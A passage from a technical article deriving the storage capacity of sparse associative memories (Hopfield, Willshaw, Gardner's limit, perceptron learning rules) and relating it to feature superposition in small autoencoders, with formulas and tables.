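which matches the sparse limit for the best possible weights, about 11 patterns per neuron at f = 0.01.

The logarithm comes from the large number of silent neurons. If recall only had to distinguish one active neuron from one silent neuron, the network could hold a load proportional to 1/f. Because it must reject about 1/f silent neurons for every active one, the gap has to be about √(2 ln(1/f)) standard deviations of the crosstalk. The formula contains ln(1/f) because the derivation allows a small fraction of errors. If recall had to be error-free, the expected number of false activations in the whole network would have to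 stay below 1, and ln N would replace ln(1/f).

### How far real networks fall short

At f = 0.01 the formula greatly overestimates the capacity. If the network held 11 patterns per neuron, the standard deviation of the crosstalk would be 0.33, a third of the gap between active and silent neurons. A threshold close to 1 would switch off almost half of the active neurons, and a threshold of 0.5 would activate too many silent ones.

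Feng and Brunel solved the full equations, including the feedback from errors, for any coding level. At f = 0.02, the best threshold is about 0.6, and their simulations of 4,000 neurons, started from stored patterns, agreed well with the theory. They also derived a correction for small f, which multiplies the capacity by the square of the best threshold. At f = 0.01, that threshold is 0.61, so the correction lowers the capacity from 11 to about 4 patterns per neuron. Even with only one neuron in a million active, the best threshold is about 0.70, and the network holds half of what the uncorrected formula predicts.

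Recall is imperfect at this limit of 4 patterns per neuron. Solving Feng and Brunel's equations at f = 0.01 shows that a recalled pattern is missing roughly a quarter of its active neurons. It also includes some falsely active neurons, about a tenth as many as the stored pattern has active neurons.

Feng and Brunel also studied connections that keep only the sign of the covariance. In the sparse limit, discarding the magnitude acts like extra noise that multiplies the crosstalk variance by π/2. This lowers the capacity by about a third, to 1/(πf ln(1/f)), which is close to the loss for dense patterns.

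A strict criterion and damaged cues reduce the capacity further. Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, simulated networks of up to 2,304 neurons with √N neurons active in each pattern. They moved a tenth of the active neurons in each cue to random positions, then let the network update up to 15 times, keeping only the √N neurons with the strongest input active at each step. They defined capacity as the number of patterns at which 90 per cent of recalls contained no errors. For each learning rule they fitted the constant c in P/N = c/(f ln(1/f)), which is 0.5 in the sparse limit. The table shows four of the seven rules, with the number of patterns each fit implies for 2,304 neurons.

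| Learning rule | Constant c | Patterns at N = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 0.043 | 1,230 |
| Covariance | 0.086 | 2,460 |
| On-off connections (Willshaw) | 0.102 | 2,910 |
| Best Bayesian rule | 0.148 | 4,230 |
| Sparse limit, for comparison | 0.5 | 14,300 |

The covariance rule stores twice as many patterns as plain counts, as the calculation of uneven use predicts. With √N active neurons, f²N equals 1, so uneven use doubles the variance of the crosstalk. The Willshaw network, which has on-off connections, does slightly better than the covariance rule, and the Bayesian rule does best. The Bayesian rule's connections are logarithms of probabilities, estimated from how often the two neurons they join are active together, separately or not at all.

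All these rules store far fewer patterns than the sparse limit predicts, but sparsity still helps. For dense patterns, N/(2 ln N) gives a capacity of 149 at this network size, and about 91 per cent of those patterns would be free of error. Under a similar criterion, the covariance rule stores more than sixteen times as many sparse patterns and recalls them from damaged cues. Each sparse pattern carries about 330 bits, compared with 2,304 for a dense one, so the total information is only about 2.4 times as large. This is 0.15 bits for each of the N² connections, barely more than the 0.14 bits in Hopfield's network at a load of 0.138, where recall contains errors.

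Graded connections have an advantage when a network is never trained on the clean patterns. Lansner and colleagues trained networks on distorted copies of each pattern and tested whether they could recall the original. The Willshaw network failed completely, because a single accidental coincidence switches a connection on permanently. Learning rules that record frequencies average out the distortions. In one network of 400 neurons at low load, about five copies per pattern were enough for 90 per cent of recalls to be correct. Stojnic's 2026 paper shows that Hopfield's network can also recover dense patterns from distorted copies, with a capacity that depends on the number of copies and how closely they resemble the original.

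### Neurons with graded activity

The neurons described so far have only two states. A threshold-linear unit has zero output until its input exceeds a threshold, and then its output is proportional to the excess. Artificial neural networks widely use the same function, called ReLU. In *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, Treves and Rolls (1991) used such units as a simplified model of real neurons. They extended earlier results to different arrangements of connections, several Hebbian rules and realistic distributions of firing rates.

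With graded activity, the fraction of active neurons no longer determines the crosstalk. The relevant quantity is

a = ⟨η⟩² / ⟨η²⟩,

the squared mean activity divided by the mean squared activity. The covariance rule again makes the signal at each neuron equal to its stored activity minus the mean, if the connections are scaled by the variance of the activities. The crosstalk variance is then ⟨η²⟩P/N. A typical activity level for an active neuron is ⟨η²⟩/⟨η⟩, the average weighted by activity. Measured in units of this level, the crosstalk variance is aP/N, so a replaces the f of the on-off network.

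For on-off patterns, a equals f. If the active neurons have exponentially distributed activities, with many weak values and a few strong ones, a is f/2, so a pattern with 10 per cent of its neurons active produces as much relative crosstalk as an on-off pattern with 5 per cent active. This comparison applies to the strong neurons, because crosstalk that leaves them intact can still obscure the weak ones.

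Schönsberg and colleagues found this loss of weak activity in threshold-linear networks with few connections per neuron. Near capacity, the threshold must be so high that most neurons with intermediate activity fall silent, and the recalled pattern is usually sparser than the stored one. They applied the theory to activity distributions recorded from nine neurons in the visual cortex during short films. A Hebbian network would store 50 to 80 per cent as many patterns as the best possible weights could with exact recall, but the patterns it recalled would be two to three times sparser than the originals.

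For sufficiently sparse patterns with four activity levels, the Hebbian network stores more than the limit for exact recall, which is possible only because it does not reproduce the patterns exactly. The limit is again higher than the Hebbian capacity when both are compared at the sparsity of the recalled patterns instead of the stored ones. Schönsberg and colleagues suggest that when only the most active neurons remain active, the recalled state may serve as a pointer that identifies a memory without containing all of its information.

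## Gardner's limit on what any weights can store

In the ten-neuron example, recall failed after pattern D was stored with the other three, because neuron 8 received three units of input when it should have stayed off. Removing the connections from neurons 1 and 2 to neuron 8 would have prevented this error by cutting that input to one unit, below the threshold of 1.5. Neuron 8 would still switch on in patterns C and D, where it would receive two units.

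In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a network could store if its weights could take any values. She fixed the patterns and asked what fraction of all possible weights would store them, whereas earlier researchers had chosen a learning rule and asked which patterns the network retained. If the fraction is above zero, suitable weights exist, even if no one knows a rule for finding them.

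### One neuron at a time

Stojnic (2013) points out in *Another look at the Gardner problem* that if the weight from neuron i to neuron j may differ from the weight from j to i, each neuron's incoming weights can be chosen separately. Each neuron receives N inputs and must produce the right output, on or off, in each of P patterns. A single threshold neuron with this task is a perceptron. The network stores the patterns if every neuron solves its own problem, so the limit for one perceptron is also the limit for the whole memory.

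Thomas Cover had already found this limit in 1965 by counting. With two inputs, the weights form an arrow in the plane, and the neuron switches on for patterns within 90 degrees of the arrow. As the arrow turns full circle, the output for each pattern changes twice. P patterns therefore allow 2P different sets of outputs, provided no two lie on the same line through the origin. With three patterns, the neuron can produce 6 of the 8 possible sets of outputs, and with four patterns, 8 of the 16.

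For N inputs, Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, gives the number of achievable sets as

C(P, N) = 2 Σ (P − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to N − 1.

Up to P = N this covers all 2^P sets of outputs, and at P = 2N it covers exactly half. The drop around 2N becomes steeper as N grows. With 100 inputs, a neuron can produce about 93 per cent of the sets for 180 patterns and 9 per cent for 220. With 10,000 inputs, it can produce almost all the sets for 19,000 patterns and almost none for 21,000. A large network can therefore store two random patterns per neuron, more than fourteen times Hopfield's 0.138.

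### The volume of solutions

Gardner reached the same number by a different method, which also handles safety margins and sparse patterns. Let xⱼ(μ) be the activity of input j in pattern μ, and let y(μ) be the output the neuron should produce, both +1 or −1. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the output, so Gardner considered only weight vectors w with Σwⱼ² = N. The Gardner volume V is the fraction of these for which

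y(μ) · Σ_j wⱼxⱼ(μ) / √N ≥ κ in every pattern μ.

The number κ is the margin. For a random pattern, the sum divided by √N has a standard deviation of 1, so a margin of 0.5 keeps the neuron's input at least half a standard deviation on the correct side of the threshold. With zero margin, a network that is exactly in a stored pattern stays there, but a single wrong neuron in the cue may prevent recall. A positive margin lets the neuron tolerate some wrong inputs.

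To find the capacity, Gardner averaged the logarithm of V over random patterns, because this average describes a typical set of patterns. The capacity cannot be read from the average of V itself. With zero margin, any given weight vector produces the right output for a random pattern half the time, so the average of V is exactly 2^(−P) at every load. At P = 3N, almost no set of patterns has a solution, but the rare sets that do keep the average of V above zero.

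The logarithm is hard to average directly. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, describe how the replica method avoids the difficulty with the identity

⟨ln V⟩ = lim (⟨Vⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0.

For a whole number n, Vⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors picked at random all store the same patterns. This probability is much easier to average. The calculation then extends the result from whole numbers down to n = 0, a step that has no general mathematical justification.

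After the averaging, the n weight vectors affect one another only through their overlaps. The overlap of two solutions w and w′ is q = (1/N) Σ_j wⱼw′ⱼ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of solutions has the same overlap, the result is

⟨ln V⟩/N = ½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + (P/N) ⟨ln H((κ + √q·t)/√(1 − q))⟩.

Here t is a standard normal variable, the last average is over t, and H(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The overlap q takes the value at which the derivative of the whole expression with respect to q is zero.

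With few patterns, the solutions point in many directions and q is close to 0. Each further pattern eliminates some of them, so those that remain resemble one another more. At capacity q reaches 1 and the volume shrinks to nothing. Near q = 1 the expression is approximately

[1 − (P/N)·c(κ)] / (2(1 − q)),

where c(κ) is the average of (t + κ)², with t + κ counted as zero whenever it is negative. Capacity is the load at which the bracket vanishes:

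P/N = 1/c(κ).

With zero margin, only positive values of t contribute. They make up half of all values and their mean square is 1, so c(0) = ½ and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's count.

A margin of 0.5 lowers the capacity to 0.96 patterns per neuron, and a margin of 1 lowers it to 0.52. At a load of 0.138, where Hopfield's network breaks down, the best weights give every neuron in every pattern a margin of 2.5. The Hebbian rule gives a slightly higher average margin at that load, about 2.7, but with a standard deviation of 1. In 0.36 per cent of cases the margin is negative and the neuron takes the wrong sign.

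### What mathematicians have proved

Cover's count proves the limit for zero margin, and later work proved Gardner's formula for positive margins. Stojnic gives a simpler proof that also explains the form of the equation. It replaces the P × N table of pattern values with two random vectors, g with one normally distributed entry per pattern and h with one per weight. It then adds κ to every entry of g and sets the negative results to zero. Inequalities that compare Gaussian random processes show that suitable weights exist if the resulting vector is shorter than h, but not if it is longer. The squared lengths are about P·c(κ) and N, so the boundary lies at P·c(κ) = N.

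In other words, each pattern takes up c(κ) on average, and a neuron with N weights can store patterns until the total reaches N. For negative margins, which tolerate some wrong outputs, Stojnic proves only that the formula gives an upper bound on the capacity. This proof settled a conjecture by the mathematician Michel Talagrand.

### Patterns with few active neurons

If a neuron should be active in only a fraction f of the patterns, its threshold can lie above its average input. Suppose the distance is b standard deviations. In the active patterns the input must rise above the threshold, and in the silent patterns it must stay below. The two kinds of pattern have different costs, and with zero margin Gardner's equation becomes

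N/P = f·c(b) + (1 − f)·c(−b),

with b chosen to make the right-hand side as small as possible. At f = 0.5 the best b is 0 and the capacity is 2. At f = 0.01 the best b is 1.72. Each active pattern then costs the neuron 3.9 units of its budget, while a silent one costs only 0.013. The average is 0.052, which gives a capacity of 19 patterns per neuron.

The table lists solutions of this equation next to those of the sparse formula, 1/(2f ln(1/f)). The last column is the number of patterns per neuron times the entropy H(f).

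| Coding level f | Threshold b | Patterns per neuron | Sparse formula | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 1.72 | 19 | 11 | 1.55 |
| 0.001 | 2.44 | 119 | 72 | 1.36 |
| 0.000001 | 4.12 | 50,600 | 36,200 | 1.08 |

Nearly all patterns are silent, so the threshold b must be high enough that each silent pattern contributes very little to the average that sets the capacity. This requires b² ≈ 2 ln(1/f). Each active pattern then contributes about b², and the active patterns together account for almost all of the average. The average is therefore about f·b² = 2f ln(1/f), and its inverse is the sparse formula. At realistic coding levels the formula is too low, by more than 40 per cent at f = 0.01.

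The equation has weaker mathematical support than the one for balanced patterns. Stojnic proved that the capacity for biased patterns cannot exceed the value it gives. The proof that networks can reach this capacity works only if the margin is at least as large as the distance between the threshold and the average input, so it does not cover zero margin.

### Sparse outputs produce the gain

In a memory that restores patterns, every neuron is both an input to the others and an output, so sparse patterns make both the inputs and the outputs sparse. In a single perceptron, the two can be varied separately. Berg and Engel (1998) did this with a replica calculation in *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns*. They found that biased inputs do not change the capacity if the outputs are balanced. If both are biased, capacity rises with the output bias but does not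 depend on how strongly the inputs are biased.

The input bias drops out because each input is a constant average plus a random part. The averages add the same amount to the neuron's total in every pattern, so they only shift the threshold. The random parts distinguish the patterns and, after rescaling, behave the same way at any coding level. Berg and Engel's perceptron needs some input bias to favour one output over the other because it lacks an adjustable threshold, which would remove that need.

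Suppose 1 per cent of a neuron's inputs are active in each pattern, but the neuron should be active in half of the patterns. Its capacity is 2 patterns per input, the same as for balanced patterns. If instead half of the inputs are active in each pattern and the neuron should be active in 1 per cent of the patterns, it can store 19 patterns per input if its threshold is adjustable.

Berg and Engel also explain the gain using Cover's count. Each set of outputs corresponds to a region in the space of weights. P patterns allow about 2^(P·H(f)) sets of outputs with a fraction f active, far fewer than 2^P when f is small. The number of regions available for these sets also falls, but more slowly, so there are enough regions up to a higher load. At two patterns per input, the typical region for balanced outputs shrinks to zero volume. With 12.5 per cent of outputs active, the typical region still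 has volume at that load, and the equation above gives a capacity of 3.4 patterns per input.

### More patterns but less information

Lowering f from 0.5 to 0.001 raises the limit from 2 to 119 patterns per neuron but reduces the information per weight from 2 bits to 1.36. This figure never falls below 0.72 bits because of the amount of capacity each active pattern uses.

In the sparse limit, almost all the information lies in which patterns activate the neuron. Each of these patterns supplies log₂(1/f) bits and takes up about 2 ln(1/f) weights, which gives 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per weight, whatever the value of f. Real networks would not come close to this limit, because the figure is still 1.08 bits per weight when only one neuron in a million is active.

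With the best possible weights, sparse patterns therefore allow more separate items to be stored, but balanced patterns store the most information per weight. With the covariance rule, sparser patterns increase both quantities, and the information per weight reaches a little under 0.4 bits at f = 0.01.

### Why a Hebbian rule reaches the same limit

The capacity of the covariance rule has the same leading term as Gardner's limit, 1/(2f ln(1/f)). This is surprising because the rule adds each pattern to the weights once, without checking the result, whereas Gardner's limit allows every weight to take its ideal value.

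The best weights can give each pattern its own strength, with larger contributions for patterns whose crosstalk pushes the neuron's input in the wrong direction. The Hebbian rule gives all active patterns the same strength. An active pattern must raise the neuron's input by about b standard deviations of the crosstalk on average, and the amount needed varies by about 1 standard deviation from pattern to pattern. If b is large, all the active patterns need nearly the same strength, so the Hebbian rule is close to optimal.

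The capacities then agree as well. Under the covariance rule, the gap between active and silent neurons is 1 and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(fP/N). If the threshold is near the top of the gap, b is 1/√(fP/N), which rearranges to P/N = 1/(f·b²), the inverse of the term f·b² in Gardner's equation.

However, b grows very slowly. It is only 1.7 at f = 0.01, so the variation between patterns is more than half the average lift, and adjusting the patterns individually helps a lot. Solving Feng and Brunel's equations at this coding level gives the Hebbian rule a capacity of 4 to 5 patterns per neuron, which is about a quarter of Gardner's limit and somewhat less than the third that they report. Even with one neuron in a million active, the rule reaches less than half of the limit. The Hebbian figures also allow errors in the recalled patterns, while Gardner's limit requires every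 neuron to be correct.

### Restricted weights and other neurons

Gardner's limit assumes that weights can take any value. If each weight can take only two values, Feng and Brunel report that the limit for balanced patterns falls from 2 to about 0.83 patterns per neuron, a result due to Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard. The simplest replica calculation puts the limit for two-valued weights at 2/π of Gardner's, or 1.27 for balanced patterns. This is too high, because it would require each weight to store 1.27 bits, and a two-valued weight holds at most one. Hanoch Gutfreund and Yaakov Stein got a better estimate by finding the load at which the average logarithm of the number of solutions falls to zero. For sparse patterns, the two estimates converge on 1/(πf ln(1/f)), or 0.46 bits per weight.

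The limit of 0.46 does not apply to the Willshaw network, which can store 0.69 bits per on-off connection. The limit assumes that each pattern has many active neurons, so that the total input to a neuron follows a normal distribution. The Willshaw network reaches its capacity with only log₂ N active neurons per pattern, too few for that assumption to hold.

Requiring the weights to follow a particular distribution can also lower capacity. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) starts from measurements showing that connection strengths in the brain often follow a lognormal distribution, with many weak connections and a few strong ones. Without this constraint, the best weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Zhong and colleagues found that capacity falls as the required distribution differs more from this one. For example,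 if the weights must be normally distributed with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their formula gives 0.5 patterns per neuron instead of 2.

The limit also depends on the kind of neuron. Benatti and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a function that switches repeatedly between the two outputs as the input grows. The capacity then increases without bound as the switching becomes more frequent. They studied the function in a model of a quantum neuron, but concluded that the gain comes from the function, so an ordinary network could reproduce it. With more frequent switching, a smaller change in input can reverse the output, so such a neuron has little protection against noise.

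### Learning rules that approach the limit

The perceptron learning rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist. It goes through the patterns repeatedly, strengthening the weights from a neuron's active inputs if the neuron is off when it should be on, and weakening them if it is on when it should be off. The rule therefore needs an error signal for each neuron, and it is unclear how the cortex could provide one.

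*A Three-Threshold Learning Rule Approaches the Maximal Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Alemi, Baldassi and colleagues, 2015) presents a rule that needs no explicit error signal. During learning, a strong external input forces each neuron into the state it should have in the pattern. Whether the neuron's total input is above or below its ordinary threshold then shows which state is correct, and the distance from the threshold shows whether the network's own connections would produce that state without the external input.

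The rule uses this information by adding a higher and a lower threshold. If the total input is above the highest threshold or below the lowest, the weights are already adequate and do not change. The weights from active neurons increase if the input is between the middle and highest thresholds, and decrease if it is between the lowest and middle thresholds. With a strong enough external input, this is essentially the perceptron learning rule.

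In simulations with 1,001 neurons, balanced patterns and error-free cues, the rule stored 1.6 patterns per neuron, against a limit of 2. That was at least eleven times as many as a Hopfield network of the same size stored. When the network also had to correct damaged cues, it stored fewer patterns, but still more than twice as many as the Hopfield network at every level of damage tested. Alemi and colleagues counted a pattern as recalled if the network settled within 1 per cent of it, which is slightly looser than Gardner's criterion. At f = 0.2 the rule reached at least 70 per cent of the theoretical capacity across a range of margins.

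The weights in this network cannot be negative, yet its limit without a margin is still 2. A common inhibitory signal subtracts the same amount from every active connection, so a weak connection acts like a negative weight. When the rule must also provide a margin, the restriction lowers the limit below Gardner's.

In one set of simulations, the capacity dropped sharply once the external input fell below about 2.4√N. The extra thresholds must also match the strength of the inputs, and for sparse patterns the inhibition has to adapt as the weights change. Learning is slow, with simulations without a margin running for up to 10,000 iterations, whereas the Hebbian rule needs each pattern only once. However, the slower rule can handle patterns that resemble one another. With patterns in five categories at f = 0.2, increasing their correlation with the typical pattern of their category from 0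 to 0.75 left the capacity almost unchanged.

Schönsberg and colleagues found that even a Hebbian rule can exceed the limit for exact storage when threshold-linear neurons have few connections and sufficiently sparse activity. It does so only because it recalls sparser versions of the stored patterns.

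## Features in a narrow layer: the superposition autoencoder

To study features that share an activation, Elhage and colleagues used a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The input x is a list of n feature values, and the layer in the middle has only m dimensions. The network computes

h = Wx and y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the m × n matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, and h is the layer's activation. The network computes output yᵢ by taking the dot product of wᵢ and h, adding a bias bᵢ and replacing a negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the mean squared difference between the output y and the input x.

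In one example, the network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were often active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

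Opposite pairs cause errors only when both features are active. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore compare this error, proportional to p², with the gain from representing one more feature, proportional to p. With p = 0.005 and active values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the gain is about 200 times the error.

### From crosstalk to features per dimension

How many features fit can be estimated in the same way as for the sparse Hopfield network. Let the directions be random unit vectors, and let about pn features be active, each with value 1. The reading for feature i, before the bias, is

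wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ.

The first term is the signal, 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. The sum is crosstalk. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an overlap with mean zero and variance 1/m, and about pn such overlaps contribute, so

crosstalk variance = pn/m.

Give every feature the same bias, −θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The argument for sparse patterns then carries over, with pn/m in place of fP/N as the crosstalk variance. False activations stay fewer than true ones only if

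n/m < θ² / (2p ln(1/p)).

As p approaches zero, θ can again move up to 1, and the result is

n/m ≈ 1/(2p ln(1/p)).

This is the capacity Feng and Brunel give for sparse patterns, with features per dimension in place of patterns per neuron and p in place of f. The match follows from comparing the two derivations, and no published paper appears to state it.

The derivation also accounts for the factor of two between the memory formula and Sarkar and Deka's expression for features. The 2 comes from the exponent of the normal distribution, e^(−u²/2). Their compressed-sensing expression applies to a different readout and sets the leading constant to 1.

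Treating the crosstalk as normally distributed noise is safer here than in a memory. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that this treatment is exact for a given activation h if the directions have independent, normally distributed entries. The readings of the inactive features are then independent normal variables with variance |h|²/m. Because this variance depends on the length of h, an input that produces a long activation has more crosstalk on every feature at once.

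The autoencoder also reads each feature only once, so errors don't feed back and make recall collapse as they do in a Hopfield network. With a fixed random code, its readings gradually become less accurate as features are added.

### How wide a layer 10,000 features need

With n = 10,000 features and k = 50 active at once, p is 0.005 and the formula gives a width of 2k ln(n/k), or 530 dimensions, which is 19 features per dimension. The crosstalk then has a standard deviation of 0.31, too large to read the features accurately. A threshold of 0.8 detects about 37 of the 50 active features but also turns on 46 inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces the false activations to about six but misses half of the active features.

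The table gives the width needed to meet stricter criteria, assuming normally distributed crosstalk and exactly 50 active features, each with value 1. The last column gives the corresponding constant c in n/m = c/(p ln(1/p)). In the sparse limit, c is 0.5.

| Criterion, per input | Width m | Features per dimension | Constant c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-limit formula | 530 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 5 false activations, 2.5 missed features | 1,220 | 8.2 | 0.22 |
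| 1 false activation, 1 missed feature | 1,670 | 6.0 | 0.16 |
| No error in 90 per cent of inputs | 2,820 | 3.5 | 0.09 |

Memories fall short of the sparse limit by a similar amount. Lansner and colleagues report that the constant in the corresponding formula for patterns is typically 0.1 to 0.2. Their fit for the covariance rule, 0.086, is close to the 0.09 in the last row, which uses a similar criterion. The match is partly coincidental, because their networks were smaller, had to repair damaged cues and could update several times.

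### A feature as a neuron, or as a stored pattern

The shared formula invites a comparison of whole networks, which can treat each feature either as a neuron or as a stored pattern.

Suppose first that each feature is a neuron. Substituting h = Wx into the output gives y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), which is one recall step in a network of n neurons with connections WᵀW, state x and coding level p. Each connection between two different features has a mean square of 1/m. Under the covariance rule, a connection in a memory of N neurons storing P patterns has a mean square of P/N². The layer therefore has as much crosstalk as a memory of n neurons that stores n²/m patterns, a load of n/m. For 10,000 features in 530 dimensions, that is about 189,000 patterns.

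However, the layer does not store 189,000 particular combinations of features. In a Hopfield network, a neuron has no connection to itself, so its signal comes from the other active neurons in the pattern. In the autoencoder, a feature's signal comes from the overlap of its direction with itself, and the other active features add only crosstalk. The layer therefore cannot fill in a feature missing from the input, the way an associative memory completes a damaged pattern, but it can transmit sparse combinations that have never occurred before.

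Now suppose that each feature is a stored pattern. Its direction is then a pattern of activity over m neurons, and storing n patterns gives a load of n/m. The coding level f is the fraction of neurons that a direction uses. The activation is a mixture of k patterns, whereas a Hopfield network normally settles into one.

In this comparison, the coding level has no effect on capacity. If a direction uses a fraction f of the neurons, each nonzero entry must be ±1/√(fm) to keep the length at 1. Two directions share about f²m neurons, and each shared neuron contributes a variance of 1/(fm)² to their overlap. The total variance is about 1/m for any f, so using fewer neurons per direction does not change the crosstalk. The sparsity of the mixture does affect capacity, through k = pn.

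| Quantity in a memory | Feature as neuron | Feature as stored pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, N | n | m |
| Coding level, f | p | Share of neurons a direction uses |
| Connections | WᵀW | No counterpart, as W lists each pattern separately |
| Patterns, P | n²/m, judged by crosstalk | n |
| Load, P/N | n/m | n/m |
| Network state | The list of feature values | A sum of k patterns |
| Does lower f raise capacity? | Yes, by the sparse formula | No |

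The load is n/m in both cases, but the sparse formula applies with p in place of f only when features correspond to neurons. The number of weights doesn't match in either case. A Hopfield network adds every new pattern to the same N² connections, so its number of weights stays fixed. The autoencoder needs m more weights for each new feature, because the readout uses that feature's direction. With 10,000 features and 530 dimensions, W has 5.3 million weights.

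### When training leaves features out

If features are assigned random directions of equal length, the layer represents all of them. A trained network may do better by omitting some features and reading the rest more accurately. Guo, Liu and Gore studied this trade-off in autoencoders with 1,000 to 65,536 equally important features. They drew new inputs at every training step so that the network could not memorise examples. Active features had values between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3.

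With n = 10,000 and k = 50, the features in narrow layers split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The direction vectors had a length of about 1 in the first group and almost zero in the second, so the layer hardly represented the second group. As the width grew, more features moved into the first group, until the second group disappeared at a critical width. Even the narrow layers used superposition, because they always represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of represented features per dimension was highest around the critical width.

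The critical width depends on what it costs to silence inactive features. Because they outnumber active ones by n/k to one, the bias must lie about √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations of crosstalk below zero. The same bias also lowers the output of every active feature. Longer direction vectors can restore the average output, but they stretch the differences between weak and strong values, so an error remains. For a layer much wider than the critical width, this error dominates the loss, the average squared error per feature:

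L ≈ (2σ²k²/(mn)) ln(n/k),

where σ² is the variance of the active values. Doubling the width halves this loss. Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 multiplies it by about 3.5.

Leaving a feature out costs the same at any width. When the layer is much narrower than the critical width and omits nearly all of its features, the loss is

L ≈ (k/n)(v² + σ²),

where v is the mean active value. It grows in proportion to k and hardly depends on m. An additional feature is worth representing once its own error, together with the crosstalk it adds to all the others, is smaller than the error from omitting it. For the values used in these experiments, the balance falls at

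m ≈ k ln(n/k).

This is 265 dimensions for 50 active features out of 10,000, exactly half of the 530 that the threshold formula requires. Guo, Liu and Gore did not locate the transition precisely in their trained networks, but they count widths of 350 and above as full representation, so the measured transition is at most about two thirds of the formula's width. A fair comparison would raise the formula's width to about 700, because values spread between 0 and 2 increase the crosstalk variance by a third.

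Trained layers narrower than the formula's width can still represent every feature because the criterion is looser. A layer learns to represent a feature if doing so lowers the squared error, even if the feature is read poorly. At a width of 350, Guo, Liu and Gore's own approximation gives a loss about half that of a layer that represents nothing. Full representation therefore means that every feature has a direction, and it begins at widths well below those needed to identify the active features reliably with a threshold.

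The approximation treats the represented features as random directions with normally distributed crosstalk. It predicted the number of represented features and the loss of the trained networks well, but slightly overestimated the loss in wide layers. The simple formula for the critical width is less reliable. It implies that the critical width rises as active values become more variable, but in the trained networks it fell. The full numerical version of the approximation reproduces this fall.

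### Features that occur more often than others

Real features differ in how often they occur, but the derivations so far use the same activation probability for all of them. Guo, Liu and Gore let the activation probability of feature i fall as a power of its rank, pᵢ ∝ i^(−ε), and kept the average number of active features the same. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

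Layers that were too narrow for all the features represented the most frequent ones first. Omitting the rarest feature adds little error, so the network gives it a direction only when the layer is wider. The critical width therefore rises as ε increases, but the loss falls because the layer represents common features better.

Guo, Liu and Gore measured how much room each feature receives by its leverage score, a number between 0 and 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and the scores of all features add up to m, so a score can be read as the share of a dimension that the feature occupies. The crosstalk variance on a feature is inversely proportional to its score. When all features are equally frequent, each gets m/n of a dimension. When frequencies differ, the more frequent features get more and have less crosstalk, so they need a less negative bias and a shorter direction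 vector.

Their analysis predicts the direction of these changes but not their size, because it assumes all probabilities are close to the average. It also averages crosstalk over all features, whereas in trained networks the most frequent features tend to have less crosstalk with one another. Two layers with the same n and m, and so the same number of features per dimension, can still differ in how accurately they represent a typical input, depending on how unevenly the features occur.

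### How much an activation tells about the input

Multiplying the number of features per dimension by the information in each, about p log₂(1/p) bits, gives

(1/(2p ln(1/p))) · p log₂(1/p) = 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per dimension.

The best weights for sparse patterns also reach 0.72 bits per connection. This is half the 1.44 bits that follow from Sarkar and Deka's expression, which allows twice as many features.

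Layers of realistic size carry less information per dimension. There are about 3 × 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features out of 10,000, so identifying one takes 450 bits. With 2,820 dimensions, enough to read 90 per cent of inputs without error, the layer carries 0.16 bits per dimension. With 1,670 dimensions, one false activation and one missed feature, it carries 0.27 bits per dimension before subtracting the information lost to these errors.

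*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* analyses sums of random vectors, a special case of the same code that provides a check on the formula above. Each of M positions in a sequence holds one of D symbols. If each position-symbol pair counts as a feature, there are n = MD features, of which k = M are active, so p = 1/D. Recognising a symbol requires the ratio of signal to crosstalk, √(N/M), to exceed the largest of the D − 1 wrong readings, which is about √(2 ln D). This limits M to N/(2 ln D). The number of features per dimension is then D/(2 ln D), which matches the same formula with p = 1/D, and the information is again 0.72 bits per neuron.

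The measured maximum was about 0.5 bits per neuron for large alphabets and nearly 0.4 for 27 symbols. Both values are below 0.72 because the alphabets are not large enough. With 27 symbols, the correct reading and the largest wrong one both vary considerably around their typical values. At the load N/(2 ln D), the readout gets about 70 per cent of the symbols right and recovers about 0.37 bits per neuron. Larger alphabets approach 0.72 very slowly because the margin depends on the square root of a logarithm. Training the code vectors and readout of a 1,000-neuron network did not improve on random vectors, and too much training could make recall worse.

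These figures count only which features are present. The features' values add more information, and how much depends on the precision required. In trained networks, where no one knows the true features, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) starts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activations into many rarely active features. The paper uses the entropy of those features' activity to estimate how many neurons the layer would need to transmit them without interference. It defines a layer as being in superposition if this estimate exceeds the layer's actual width. The measure indicates how much the layer compresses, but a threshold readout may recover less than the layer contains.

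### Fixed patterns and unlimited combinations

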